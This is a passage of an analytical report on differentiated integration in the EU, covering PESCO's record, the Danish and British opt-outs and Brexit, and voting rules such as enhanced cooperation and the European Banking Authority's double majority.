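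France was disappointed, and within months it launched the European Intervention Initiative, a smaller group outside the EU for countries ready to act together in a crisis. Hofer and Leuprecht find this group has stayed largely informal and struggled to produce tangible results. Its record is a reason to doubt that PESCO would have achieved much more with fewer members.

### Twenty commitments and separate projects

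All PESCO members accept 20 legally binding commitments, most of which appear in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2017/2315* (2017). For example, members promise to increase their defence budgets regularly in real terms and to take part in at least one project that provides a strategically relevant capability.

Many of the other commitments require very little. Members are to raise investment to 20 per cent of defence spending and research to 2 per cent, but both figures are collective benchmarks, so a state that falls short has not clearly broken a promise. Another commitment binds members only to "considering" the joint use of existing equipment. Members also promise to make deployable formations available, but the text excludes any readiness, standing or standby force, whereas the original protocol had required units that could deploy within 30 days.

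Every year, each member updates a national plan that explains how it will meet the commitments. The EU's foreign policy chief, with help from the European Defence Agency and the EU's diplomatic and military staff, then reports to the Council on each member's performance. The Council can suspend a member that no longer meets its obligations, but it has never done so.

Groups of members carry out the projects and mostly pay for them. One state usually coordinates a project, the other participants help to decide on it, and observers follow it without a vote. The voting rules make it easy to admit a member to PESCO and hard to do much with it afterwards:

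| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Set up PESCO | Qualified majority of all EU members |
| Admit a member later | Qualified majority of PESCO members |
| Suspend a member | Qualified majority of the other PESCO members |
| Leave PESCO | None, only a notification |
| Approve projects or change the commitments | All PESCO members |
| Run a project or admit another PESCO member to it | All participants in the project |
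| Admit a non-EU state to a project | All participants in the project, then all PESCO members |

Malta may attend the Council's discussions of PESCO but has no vote. This design prevents states that stay out from vetoing decisions, but it gives a veto to each of the 26 participating states, including those that joined with little enthusiasm.

A non-EU state can join individual projects but not PESCO itself. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1639* (2020) requires the state to share the EU's values, add substantial value to the project and have an agreement with the EU on protecting classified information. Its participation must not make the EU dependent on it. The decision also allows the project's participants to ask the Council to suspend the state's participation.

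In 2021, the United States, Canada and Norway joined the Military Mobility project, which simplifies moving troops and equipment across borders. Britain and Switzerland followed. Turkey also applied, but political tensions with EU members kept it out. Only two other projects have a non-EU participant, Canada in one on logistics and Switzerland in one on cyber training. According to Hofer and Leuprecht, no project that develops weapons or technology has an outside participant, partly because an outside partner might not get full use of the resulting intellectual property.

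### Results after eight years

According to PESCO's official website, the "overwhelming majority" of members had met their commitments on rising budgets and on investment by 2025, but more effort was needed on cooperation.

PESCO probably contributed little to the rise in defence spending. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence by 2035. Poland spends more on defence relative to GDP than any other EU member, but it coordinates only one PESCO project. It has bought many of its weapons from the United States and South Korea, which could deliver faster.

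The projects are a better test, because they would not exist in this form without PESCO. Cordet, who used to work on PESCO for the French defence ministry, wrote the most detailed independent study, *X-Ray (or Post-Mortem?) of Permanent Structured Cooperation and Insights for European Cooperation* (2026). Members had launched 83 projects by the end of 2025 and closed nine of them, most without results. Cordet found that three of the 83 had achieved their objectives, 45 had produced partial results (such as a common list of military requirements), and 35 had produced nothing usable.

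Hofer and Leuprecht count four completed projects, but only two of these are also on Cordet's list:

| Project | Participants | Cordet | Hofer and Leuprecht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Mobility | 30 | Delivered | Not counted as completed |
| European Medical Command | 14 | Delivered | Completed |
| Unmanned ground vehicles | 10 | Delivered | Completed |
| Crisis response force planning | 8 | Partial results | Completed |
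| Platform for sharing cyber threat information | 6 | Partial results | Completed |

The cyber platform was not really finished in September 2026, when the European Defence Agency's *More PESCO projects enter delivery phase, report shows* (2026) listed it among the projects still moving towards procurement.

Hofer and Leuprecht calculate that the median PESCO project is planned to take about seven years from announcement to completion. At that pace, roughly half of the 34 projects from 2017 and 2018 should have been finished by the end of 2025, so finishing three or four is a poor result, even allowing for how long defence projects take. The record has improved a little since then. According to the European Defence Agency, a network of logistics hubs now operates across Europe, and a cyber coordination centre is becoming a permanent EU body.

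Interest in new projects has fallen. Counting the coordinator, projects from 2017 have an average of 9.1 participants and those from 2025 only 2.4. Without Military Mobility, the 2017 average would be just under eight, and older projects have had more time to attract members. But the 2025 projects have also attracted no observers.

Some PESCO projects may exist mainly to attract EU funding. The European Defence Fund, which finances joint research and development, pays an extra 10 percentage points of the cost if the work is linked to a PESCO project. Cordet argues that governments therefore invented PESCO projects to match whatever the fund was about to finance, and that some are empty shells. The European Defence Agency presents the links to the fund, which 30 projects now have, as a reason for PESCO's progress. The number of links can't show which view is right, because an empty project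 can also be linked to the fund.

The Council completed its latest strategic review in November 2024. It confirmed PESCO's principles and concluded that the 20 commitments "should be updated and streamlined", according to the Council of the EU's *Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO)*. The Council also wanted the Commission to check with governments whether a claimed link to a PESCO project was real, although two governments that both want the bonus can simply confirm it. Many states had wanted every new project to have at least three members, but most of the projects that Germany launched in May 2025 had two.

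Official reports have become more candid since the review. The European Defence Agency's *PESCO Projects' Progress Report* (2025) recommended considering the closure of some stalled projects. The agency also attributed many of Europe's persistent military shortfalls to "uneven commitments by Member States" (European Defence Agency (2025)).

### Whether separate projects solve the dilemma

The willing states have pursued several of their most ambitious plans outside PESCO, although its two-level design was intended to bring such plans in as projects. France and Germany are developing a tank system and, with Spain, a combat aircraft system outside PESCO. A European initiative on long-range missiles, which includes Britain, is also separate.

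PESCO's design has moved the choice between inclusive and ambitious cooperation from membership to individual projects. Decisions within a project need unanimity, so each additional participant is another possible veto, and the founders have a reason to keep the group small. They then leave out states that might have shared the cost or bought the product. This exclusion is milder than exclusion from PESCO as a whole, because a country left out of a missile project keeps its vote in the Council and can start a project of its own.

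The results also cast doubt on the assumption that large groups achieve less. The three projects that Cordet counts as delivered have between 10 and 30 participants, compared with an average of about five across all 83 projects. He concludes that real interest and a good proposal matter more than the number of participants. Estonia's few, clearly defined projects have progressed the most.

But three projects are too few to prove this, and the easiest tasks may attract the most members. Military Mobility is largely about permits and paperwork, and simpler customs forms don't hurt any country's arms industry. Developing aircraft together is harder, because each government wants its own manufacturers to get the work. Even small groups have this problem. The combat aircraft system has only three governments behind it, and their companies still spent years arguing over who should lead.

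Cordet's main explanation is that PESCO did not make cooperation any easier. It has no money of its own and no staff to manage a weapons programme, and the yearly reports on 20 commitments tired out national officials. If that is right, stricter entry criteria would have produced a smaller group that still lacked its own money and programme staff.

PESCO's defenders can reply that it was meant to do more than produce equipment. The founding members described an inclusive PESCO as a "strong political signal" that governments were taking common defence seriously. Wide membership also reassured suspicious countries such as Poland and Lithuania, which feared that PESCO might weaken NATO. Both joined, and Lithuania went on to lead the cyber response teams that Ukraine asked for in February 2022. Military Mobility could hardly work without the countries that troops have to cross.

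In 2017, Fiott and colleagues described a further hope that permanent commitments and mutual scrutiny would gradually change how national ministries think. According to PESCO's website, governments now refer more to EU tools in their national planning, which is some evidence of habit. The fall in participation is evidence against this, since governments that had acquired a habit of cooperating should be joining more projects, although officials may just be too busy with the 74 projects still open. The case for legitimacy is stronger than that for habit, because it rests on states that would otherwise have stayed outside and perhaps objected.

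### Loans, coalitions and a security council

When governments wanted to rearm quickly, they did not give PESCO the leading role. In March 2025 the Commission proposed Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a €150 billion programme of cheap loans, mainly for buying weapons together. The Council adopted it about ten weeks later by qualified majority, using an emergency clause that gave the European Parliament no vote.

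SAFE handles the dilemma differently from PESCO. Any EU member could apply, but it received loans only for specific purchases, so a government had no reason to join just to be present. Nineteen members applied. Poland, which had been reserved about PESCO, was due to receive the largest share, €43.7 billion. Germany, which can borrow cheaply by itself, did not ask for a loan.

Moving quickly meant accepting less cooperation. Purchases normally had to involve at least two countries, but until the end of May 2026 governments could also use the loans to buy alone. Some of the money will probably pay for weapons governments would have bought anyway.

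A newer EU programme is meant to combine large groups of countries with large projects. In September 2026 the Council approved five "European Defence Projects of Common Interest", which cover drones, the sea and seabed, space, air and missile defence, and the eastern border. Norway and Ukraine are partners, according to The Brussels Times' *EU member states unite on drones, missile defence, and seabed security* (2026).

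Großwald's *Council Identifies the First Five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) reported that each project has between 17 and 28 participants. The EU is providing a total of €325 million for the five, although a single project may cost up to €80 billion. National governments will therefore have to supply nearly all the money, as they do in PESCO. EUISS's *Joining forces* (2026) warns that fragmented priorities and inadequate funding could hold the projects back.

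Governments went outside the EU to organize military support for Ukraine. Britain and France began forming a "Coalition of the Willing" in March 2025, which let Britain take a leading part and left Hungary without a veto. The coalition has no entry criteria or binding commitments, and its members differ greatly in what they are willing to do. In September 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that 26 countries had promised to contribute to a force for Ukraine after a ceasefire. Italy had ruled out sending soldiers, though it still attends the coalition's summits. An informal coalition can therefore form quickly but still leave the most dangerous work to a few members.

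The proposed European Security Council would be openly selective. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for one in September 2026, with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine among its members. In January the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, had suggested a body of 10 to 12 members that would coordinate and take decisions in a crisis. The largest powers would have permanent seats, and smaller countries would rotate every six months.

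Such a council might act faster than 27 governments, but Internationale Politik Quarterly's *A European Security Council* (2026) warns that it could permanently marginalise smaller states. The choice of criteria matters as much as the number of seats. France's elite version of PESCO would have selected states by what they were prepared to do, whereas Kubilius would choose permanent members by criteria such as population and military strength. Greece and Estonia would probably have to wait their turn for a seat, even though Greece spent 3.1 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2025.

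## The Danish and British opt-outs

Denmark stayed out of PESCO until 2023 because of an opt-out it had obtained three decades earlier, after its voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty. Britain obtained its first opt-outs from the same treaty. Denmark is still in the EU, while Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left in January 2020. Each side of the debate over whether opt-outs help keep a country in the EU can therefore cite one of the two countries.

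### Containment or precursor

Supporters of opt-outs usually argue that they contain a conflict:

1. Voters object to particular policies, such as a common currency, and not to membership as a whole.
2. An opt-out keeps those policies away from them.
3. Voters who no longer face the policies have less reason to want to leave.
4. The other members can go ahead, so they have no reason to push the country out.

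Critics regard an opt-out as a precursor to exit:

1. By opting out, a government confirms that its country is separate from the rest, and voters and parties come to treat this as normal.
2. The insiders decide more and more without the country, so it loses influence.
3. Voters have seen one exemption succeed and resent decisions made without them, so they ask for more exemptions.
4. At some point the other members refuse, and leaving is the only exemption left.

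Both arguments could be wrong. Countries with strong national identities are more likely to opt out, and the same attitudes may make them more likely to leave. Opt-outs and exits would then occur in the same countries even if opting out had no effect on leaving. Testing either argument therefore requires looking at how influence, public opinion and the government's demands changed after each opt-out, not just observing that Britain had many opt-outs and left.

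### Denmark's five referendums

On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty by fewer than 50,000 votes. The vote held up the treaty for all twelve members. Many people feared that Denmark would have to leave altogether, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Not quite in, not quite out* (2012). That December, at a summit in Edinburgh, the twelve governments agreed on special terms for Denmark without reopening the treaty. These covered four subjects:

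- Denmark would keep its own currency and monetary policy.
- It would take no part in EU decisions with defence implications.
- EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship.
- In justice and home affairs, Denmark would take part fully as long as governments cooperated by unanimity, but not if the field became supranational.

The European Council (1992) text also protected the other members. It applied only to Denmark, so no other state could claim the same terms, and Denmark agreed not to prevent closer cooperation among the others. Denmark may give up all or part of the arrangement at any time, but it must then apply every relevant measure already in force.

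Danes accepted the treaty on these terms in 1993 and have since voted three times on whether to drop or loosen an opt-out. The results up to 2015 come from Statistics Denmark's *Statistisk Årbog 2017* (2017), and the last from Pedersen, Beach and colleagues (2023), in *Danish defense opt-out referendum, 1 June 2022*:

| Vote | Question | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | Maastricht Treaty | 49.3% | 50.7% | 83.1% |
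| May 1993 | Maastricht with the Edinburgh terms | 56.7% | 43.3% | 86.5% |
| September 2000 | Adopt the euro | 46.8% | 53.2% | 87.6% |
| December 2015 | Replace the justice opt-out with a right to join measures case by case | 46.9% | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| June 2022 | End the defence opt-out | 66.9% | 33.1% | 65.8% |

Denmark's citizenship opt-out lost its purpose without a separate vote, because the Amsterdam Treaty stated for all members that EU citizenship does not replace national citizenship. The justice opt-out excluded Denmark from very little in 1993, but it became more important as the Amsterdam and Lisbon treaties moved asylum, borders and then police matters to supranational decision-making, in which Denmark could not take part.

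Denmark's defence opt-out mattered little until EU defence policy began to grow after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Denmark used it 235 times between 1993 and 2022. Pedersen and colleagues interviewed the same 1,249 voters before and after the 2022 referendum on ending the opt-out, which followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Among yes voters, 92 per cent rated solidarity with the foreign and security policies of Denmark's European neighbours as important or very important, and about 80 per cent said the same of Danish influence in the EU. Only about half considered it important to join EU military missions.

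In this case losing influence led Denmark to give up an opt-out, the reverse of what the precursor argument predicts. But Danes had not become keener on integration in general. In both 2015 and 2022, a majority told pollsters they did not want "more EU". Pedersen and colleagues doubt that voters would give up the other two opt-outs as readily, because Denmark keeps a veto over EU defence decisions but would not have one over most justice policy or the euro.

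### Britain from Maastricht to the 2016 referendum

At Maastricht, John Major's Conservative government obtained opt-outs from the euro and the Social Chapter, an agreement on common rules for working conditions. Tony Blair's Labour government accepted the Social Chapter soon after it took office in 1997. The same year, the Amsterdam Treaty exempted Britain from Schengen and let it choose case by case whether to join EU measures on asylum, immigration and civil law. The Lisbon Treaty extended this choice to police and criminal justice.

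In the year to November 2014, the British government decided 33 times whether to join an EU measure, according to the Home Office's *Fifth Annual Report to Parliament* (2015). It joined 21 and stayed out of 12, including common rules on legal aid for suspects, which it thought each country should settle for itself.

The same government also used a much larger opt-out. Under the Lisbon Treaty, police and criminal justice measures from before December 2009 would come under the full jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice in December 2014. Britain could opt out before then, but only from all of the measures together, and it gave notice in July 2013 that it would. UK Parliament (2014) counted around 110 measures and reported that ministers wanted to rejoin 35, including the European arrest warrant. Britain rejoined those 35 on 1 December 2014.

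Britain could leave EU police and criminal justice measures without anyone's agreement, but it had to ask to rejoin them. The House of Lords European Union Committee's *EU police and criminal justice measures* explained that Britain could notify the Council of its "wish" to rejoin and would have no vote on the transitional arrangements. By rejoining only some measures, ministers could tell sceptical voters that they had taken back dozens of powers, while the police kept the tools they valued most.

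By then David Cameron had promised to renegotiate Britain's membership and hold a referendum. In February 2016 he and the other leaders agreed on a settlement with these main terms:

- The treaties' references to "ever closer union" would not commit Britain to further political integration.
- Euro countries would not discriminate against members outside the euro or make them pay for euro rescues.
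- If immigration from the EU was exceptionally high, the Council could authorize a member to limit in-work benefits for newly arrived EU workers, for up to four years per worker. Britain could use this brake for seven years.
- Members could adjust child benefit for children living abroad to the cost of living there.
- National parliaments with at least 55 per cent of the votes allotted to them could stop the Council from discussing a draft law unless it met their objections.

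Many voters wanted Britain to limit how many EU citizens came to work, but the settlement did not allow this. It would have taken effect only if Britain stayed in the EU, so it lapsed when 51.9 per cent voted to leave on 23 June 2016, on a turnout of 72.2 per cent.

### Taking part without giving up the opt-out

According to the precursor argument, countries that opt out lose influence and drift away from the insiders. Denmark shows how a government can limit that drift. *Post-functional differentiation, functional reintegration* (Migliorati, 2021) identifies several ways Denmark followed justice policies it had opted out of. It signed parallel agreements with the EU, such as the one that applies the Dublin rules on asylum. It also copied EU laws into national legislation, and it has a special arrangement for Schengen that gives it six months to decide whether to adopt each new measure. Denmark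 has so far adopted every one. If it declines a measure, the other members may take "appropriate measures" against it.

Genschel and colleagues treat such conduct as the normal result of an opt-out from core state powers, and a working paper by the same three researchers has the figures. In *Report on patterns of variation in DI*, Jachtenfuchs, Genschel and Migliorati (2022) listed 81 EU funds, agencies and similar bodies in justice, defence and monetary policy since Maastricht. Each time the EU created one, every country with an opt-out in that field had an opportunity to take part anyway:

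| Country | Opportunities | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 89 | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 76% |
| Ireland | 38 | 89% |
| Sweden | 7 | 57% |
| All four | 181 | 73% |

The overall share of 73 per cent probably exaggerates how much these countries wanted to return. Some of the justice bodies date from the years when governments decided by unanimity, and the three countries with justice opt-outs took part in those by default. Britain also opposed the 2010 rescue fund that the EU budget guaranteed, but the Council adopted it by qualified majority and Britain could not stay out. The count also gives a minor fund the same weight as Europol. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that an opt-out cuts a country off from a whole policy.

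Jachtenfuchs and colleagues explain the pattern by who loses when a country is absent. If its absence hurts both sides, they cooperate on terms that suit both, but if it hurts only the outsider, the outsider returns on the insiders' terms, as Denmark did in Schengen. They cited Denmark's absence from EU defence as an exclusion that harmed neither side much, since Denmark could act through NATO. Within weeks of the paper's publication, Danes voted to end that opt-out. The harm from staying out can therefore change quickly, and it includes damage to a country's standing among its allies, which is difficult to measure.

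A country's legal status can also mislead in the other direction. Schilin and Schramm (2025), in *Insider, outsider, or both*, compared formal status with conduct in the euro and Schengen crises. They expect outsiders to take part if they depend heavily on the insiders and the issue is not controversial at home, and insiders to hold back when the reverse is true. In the asylum crisis, for example, eight Schengen insiders reintroduced border checks. The rescue of Ireland in 2010 is harder to explain, because bailouts were very unpopular in Britain, yet Britain, Denmark and Sweden together lent Ireland €4.8 billion on top of the euro countries' help. Denmark's largest bank owned an Irish subsidiary, and Ireland took about 5 per cent of British exports. The British finance minister, George Osborne, justified the loan by calling Ireland "our very closest economic neighbour".

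Money and agreements do not restore the vote a country loses by opting out, so officials had to compensate in other ways. *Opting out of an ever closer union* (Adler-Nissen, 2011) draws on 123 interviews with officials from Britain, Denmark, 11 other countries and the EU's institutions. In Brussels, Danish diplomats described their opt-outs as "temporary measures" or "minor technical problems", although politicians at home defended them as guarantees of sovereignty. British officials explained their absence from Schengen as a practical consequence of living on an island. The British Treasury had a unit preparing for the euro from 1997 to 2010, though officials admitted the unit was mostly for show.

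The European Commission made Denmark's position more uncomfortable by requiring parallel agreements to be exceptional, temporary and fully in the EU's interest. It saw Denmark giving up its opt-out as the long-term solution. After the 2015 referendum, Denmark lost its membership of Europol and had to negotiate a weaker arrangement. Britain's right to join measures case by case served it better, because Britain could vote on a law if it opted in at the start.

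Adler-Nissen concludes that opt-outs protect sovereignty less than voters believe. Her interviews are good evidence of how officials behaved, but weaker evidence of how much influence they kept, since diplomats have reason to think their own efforts worked. The interviews also reveal a weakness in the containment argument. If officials quietly adopt the policies that voters rejected, the opt-out does not remove the grievance and may add a new one if voters find out. Adler-Nissen reports that most Danes did not know about the parallel agreements.

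### Public opinion after an opt-out

The containment argument predicts that scepticism will subside after an opt-out, while the precursor argument predicts that it will grow. Malang and Schraff (2024), in *How differentiated integration shapes the constraining dissensus*, tested both predictions with data on all voluntary treaty opt-outs from 1994 to 2018. They measured public opinion with a Eurobarometer question about how fast people would like "building Europe" to proceed, from 1 (standing still) to 7 (as fast as possible), and party positions with election manifestos.

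The study used panel matching because sceptical countries seek more opt-outs, which would distort a simple comparison of countries with many and few. Suppose a country obtains an opt-out in 2012. The method matches it with countries that did not obtain one that year but had the same record of opt-outs over the previous three years, and were similar in public opinion, economic performance and other respects. It then compares how opinion changed in that country and in its matches. The difference, averaged over all such cases, is the estimated effect of an opt-out.

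After an opt-out, the desired speed fell by about 0.13 points, as if 13 in every 100 people had chosen an answer one step slower. Parties' average support for the EU also fell, by two fifths of a standard deviation. Both effects were statistically significant for only two years. Afterwards, the estimates stayed negative but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

This is evidence against the hope that opt-outs win over sceptics, but only weak evidence that they lead to exit. The bottom of the scale means a standstill, not withdrawal, so someone content with membership as it is could choose it. Pollsters did not ask the question every year, so Malang and Schraff had to estimate 30 per cent of the values for the older members and 45 per cent for the newer ones. When they used a more cautious method for the older members alone, the effect was larger but faded sooner. They also gave all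 opt-outs equal weight, although many of those in 2006 concerned the Prüm Convention on police data, which few voters can have noticed.

The long-run trends in the same data fit the precursor argument badly. Denmark obtained new opt-outs in eight of the years studied and Sweden in seven, yet Danes and Swedes came to want faster integration over the period.

Earlier studies, which Malang and Schraff summarize, found that opt-outs can improve how people see the EU. In a study of Denmark's 2015 referendum, Schraff and Schimmelfennig found that Eurosceptics in particular considered the EU more democratic after they had been able to keep their opt-out. Vergioglou and Hegewald found that the EU's image improved in countries that got an exemption their voters wanted, and worsened where the other members imposed an exclusion or refused a request. These results are compatible with those of Malang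 and Schraff, because voters may think better of an organization that accepted their refusal and still not want it to do more.

### Whether the opt-outs led to Brexit

Malang and Schraff call Brexit an "extreme but telling case", in which Britain kept asking for more until it chose "the ultimate opt-out". But between 1997 and 2010, British governments gave up one opt-out, joined many justice measures and went to court to get into Frontex. British demands increased again only after 2010, when there were other reasons for them. The euro was in crisis, immigration from the EU was high, and the anti-EU party UKIP was taking votes from the Conservatives.

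The loss of influence is the more convincing link between the opt-outs and Brexit. Britain vetoed a treaty change in 2011 and negotiated safeguards in the 2016 settlement because it worried that the euro countries would act as a bloc, a worry it would not have had as a member of the euro. But this concerned ministers and banks more than voters. Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer, polled more than 12,000 people on referendum day. Among Leave voters, 49 per cent said their main reason was that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain, and 33 per cent named control over immigration and borders.

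Britain had no opt-out from the free movement of EU workers. In 2004 it could have kept out workers from the new eastern members for up to seven years, as most of the older members did for at least part of that time, but it opened its labour market at once. When Cameron later sought limits, the other members would not grant an exemption, so containment was never tried on the issue that probably mattered most.

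Differentiated integration also worked imperfectly where Britain did have opt-outs. A week before the 2016 referendum, UKIP unveiled a poster showing a long line of migrants on the border between Croatia and Slovenia, under the words "Breaking Point". Britain was outside Schengen and still checked passports at its own border, but an opt-out can't stop voters from holding a policy's failures against the EU.

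British hostility to membership is also older than the opt-outs. Britain held its first referendum on leaving in 1975, two years after joining, and 67 per cent voted to stay. In 1983 the Labour Party promised withdrawal in its manifesto. The attitudes that led Britain to opt out in 1992 could have led to a vote on membership whatever had happened at Maastricht.

The opt-outs may even have delayed that vote. Major struggled to get the Maastricht Treaty through parliament even with the opt-outs, and would surely have failed if it had committed Britain to joining the euro. Any account of what would have followed is guesswork, but the other eleven members might have signed a side treaty, and Britain might have stayed in the old Community for decades. The opt-outs probably postponed a conflict over the currency and had little effect on the one over immigration. But the margin was under four percentage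 points, so resentment of the euro bloc could have tipped the result.

### What Denmark and Ireland add

Denmark had almost the same opt-outs as Britain, plus one on defence, and it stayed in the EU. Opt-outs therefore do not inevitably lead to exit, though Britain's departure shows that they do not reliably prevent it either. It is impossible to tell from these two cases how much an opt-out changes the odds of leaving, because the countries differ in too many other ways. For example, Danish voters could reject the euro in 2000 and the change to the justice opt-out in 2015 without putting membership at risk. British voters had no national referendum on Europe between 1975 and 2016, when they were asked whether to leave altogether. That difference may have mattered as much as the opt-outs themselves.

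Ireland has long had opt-outs similar to Britain's from Schengen and justice policy, but it has no sizeable exit movement. In most years of the past decade, polls have found that more than four in five Irish people want to stay in the EU. Even so, Irish voters don't approve of everything the EU does. They rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, and approved each in a second vote after receiving guarantees on subjects such as neutrality and abortion.

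Ireland's case weakens the precursor argument, because two decades of formal separation in justice policy did not make Irish voters want to leave the EU. It doesn't support the containment argument either, since there was no demand for exit to contain. Unlike Britain, Ireland opted out largely to keep its border with Northern Ireland open, not to keep the EU at a distance. Despite its opt-outs, it has taken up 34 of its 38 opportunities to participate, a higher share than any other outsider. In 2024, four years after Britain left, the Irish parliament voted to join much of the EU's new pact on migration and asylum.

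## Who votes when only some members take part

When a country opts out of a policy, the other members must still settle whether it may help decide on that policy. One principle they can appeal to is that states should not decide on a rule that does not bind them, because they could weaken or block it without any loss to themselves. Another is that any state affected by a rule should be heard, because the participating states have little reason to consider harm to others.

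The two principles lead to different voting rules. Suppose seven of ten countries agree on common rules for large banks, and an eighth, which stays out, hosts many of those banks' branches. The first principle gives votes only to the seven, while the second also gives the eighth some influence, which could range from a seat in the discussion to a veto. The principles hardly conflict when the rules have little effect on outsiders, as with divorce law, but the conflict is serious in banking. Some organizations base votes on other criteria, such as capital in the European Stability Mechanism or participation in a particular programme in the European Space Agency.

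### A majority among nine

In enhanced cooperation, member states that do not take part may speak in the Council but not vote. Where the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires unanimity, only the participants have to agree, according to Article 330 in its *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*. The qualified majority is also different, because nine participating states could not supply the 15 votes the Council normally requires. Article 238(3) sets it at 55 per cent of the participating states, representing 65 per cent of their population.

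Suppose nine states take part, with populations of 80, 60, 20, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 million, or 200 million in all. Fifty-five per cent of nine is 4.95, so a law needs votes from at least five states that together have at least 130 million people.

| Votes against | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest state | 8 | 60% | Passes |
| The largest and the smallest | 7 | 59% | Fails |
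| The four smallest | 5 | 90% | Passes |
| The five smallest | 4 | 85% | Fails |

The law in the first row passes with less than 65 per cent because of a special rule on blocking. Blocking a law on population grounds takes at least one more state than the smallest number of participants that could together hold more than 35 per cent of the group's population. Here the largest state alone has 40 per cent, so it needs one other state to block the law, while in the full Council it would need at least three.

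Five ministers can thus make EU law in a union of 27, though it binds only the nine participating countries. Narrow votes should be rare. EU Monitor's *Enhanced cooperation* points out that the participants have already chosen to work together and that nearly all of them usually vote in favour. Where the treaties require unanimity, Article 333 lets the participants switch to majority voting among themselves, except in defence. Non-participants have no vote on the switch, but every participant must agree to it, so it was little help to the eleven states that could not agree on a transaction tax.

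### Why everyone takes part in the other institutions

The European Parliament, the Commission and the Court of Justice do not exclude members from countries that stay out. *The enhanced cooperation*, by the French free-software association April, explains that the whole Parliament voted on the unitary patent regulation, while only the 25 participating governments had to agree in the Council.

The legal reason is that ministers in the Council represent their states, while members of the Parliament represent the EU's citizens as a whole. Commissioners must act in the general interest of the EU and may not take instructions from governments. The judges have to keep a law for nine countries consistent with the law for all 27. Separate parliaments would also be impractical, because the completed projects have had different participants and almost every one would have needed a new chamber.

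Critics object that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) elected in non-participating countries help decide laws that bind only the participating ones. The objection is strongest when the group is small. If the nine member states with the fewest seats started a project together, they would have 80 of the 720 MEPs, and the other 640 would come from countries that the project's laws did not bind. On laws for the euro area, 164 MEPs come from countries outside the euro.

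Those members can block a law or demand changes only where the Parliament has a real say, and they cannot impose one, because the participating governments must also approve it in the Council. The Parliament gives only an opinion on family law, so they had no such power over the rules on divorce and couples' property. They did have it over the Ukraine loan, but the three non-participating countries hold only 57 seats between them, and the Parliament had consented to the project by a margin of 364 votes. The objection is sound in principle but has had little practical effect so far.

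### The double majority at the European Banking Authority

The European Banking Authority drafts technical rules for banks in all 27 member states, and the heads of the national supervisors vote on them. Britain feared that supervisors from the banking union would vote as a bloc and decide the rules for London too. The rules bind every member state, so the first principle gave no reason to take away anyone's vote. The problem was how to stop a permanent majority from ignoring the other members.

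In 2013 the legislators introduced a double majority. A technical standard needs the usual qualified majority and a simple majority in each of two groups, the members of the banking union and the other EU countries. With 21 countries in the banking union, six outside it and all of them present, a standard needs at least 15 votes, including 11 from the first group and 4 from the second. A proposal backed by all 21 banking union members and three of the other countries would fail despite having 24 of the 27 votes. The three countries blocking it could be Denmark, Hungary and Sweden, which together have about 6 per cent of the EU's population.

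The protection becomes stronger for each outsider as their number falls:

| Countries outside the banking union | Votes needed from them | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (November 2014) | 6 | 5 |
| 6 (today) | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Denmark has an opt-out from the euro, so it could quite possibly become the last country outside. A rule designed to protect a large minority would then let Denmark, with little more than 1 per cent of the EU's population, block a banking standard for all 27 members.

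The legislators partly foresaw this problem. Once only four outsiders are left, the Commission must review the voting rules. From then on, a decision on a dispute between supervisors or a breach of EU law needs the support of only one outsider, so the outsiders can block it only if they all refuse. This works with three or four outsiders, but a single remaining outsider would have the same veto as under the stricter rule. A fixed minimum, such as ending the protection when fewer than three outsiders remain, would avoid the problem but leave the last two unprotected when they are most isolated.

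### English votes for English laws

Britain has had a similar dispute in its parliament. In 1977 Tam Dalyell, the member for West Lothian in Scotland, asked why Scottish members should vote on English matters if a Scottish assembly was to decide the same matters for Scotland. The "West Lothian question" became practical after the Scottish Parliament opened in 1999. In January 2004 the House of Commons backed higher university fees in England by five votes, and the government would have lost without the votes of Scottish Labour members.

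In October 2015 the House of Commons adopted a procedure called "English votes for English laws". The Speaker certified which parts of a bill applied only to England, or only to England and Wales, and dealt with matters that Scotland decided for itself. Those parts then needed the consent of the MPs from the area concerned as well as a majority of the whole House. Like the banking authority's rule, this gave one group a veto but did not let it pass anything alone.

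The limits of the English veto became clear in March 2016, when the government tried to relax Sunday trading hours in England and Wales. It lost by 317 votes to 286, and would have won if the Scottish National Party had abstained. The party argued that the change would also put pressure on Sunday pay in Scotland, because large retailers employ people there too. It was appealing to the second principle against the first. The veto could not help the government, which needed extra votes to pass the change.

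The Commons suspended the procedure in April 2020 and abolished it in July 2021. English members had never used it to stop a bill that the whole House supported. But the Conservatives governed throughout and held most English seats, so a clash was unlikely. A government with a majority in the United Kingdom but not in England would have been a harder test, because it could have stayed in office without being able to pass its own laws on English schools or hospitals. Partial voting is easier among ministers in the EU's Council than in a parliament, because no government depends on the Council's votes to stay in power.

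### New members with fewer votes

In 2026 EU governments began to discuss the reverse of an opt-out, in which a new member would have to obey the rules without having a full vote on them. In June, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed discussing temporary limits on new members' votes where the EU treaties require unanimity. Their examples were foreign policy, the long-term budget and parts of the enlargement process, according to European Western Balkans' *EU members propose improved accession treaties to uphold support for enlargement* (2026). The five countries argued that better accession treaties would help win public support, which matters because every member has to ratify these treaties.

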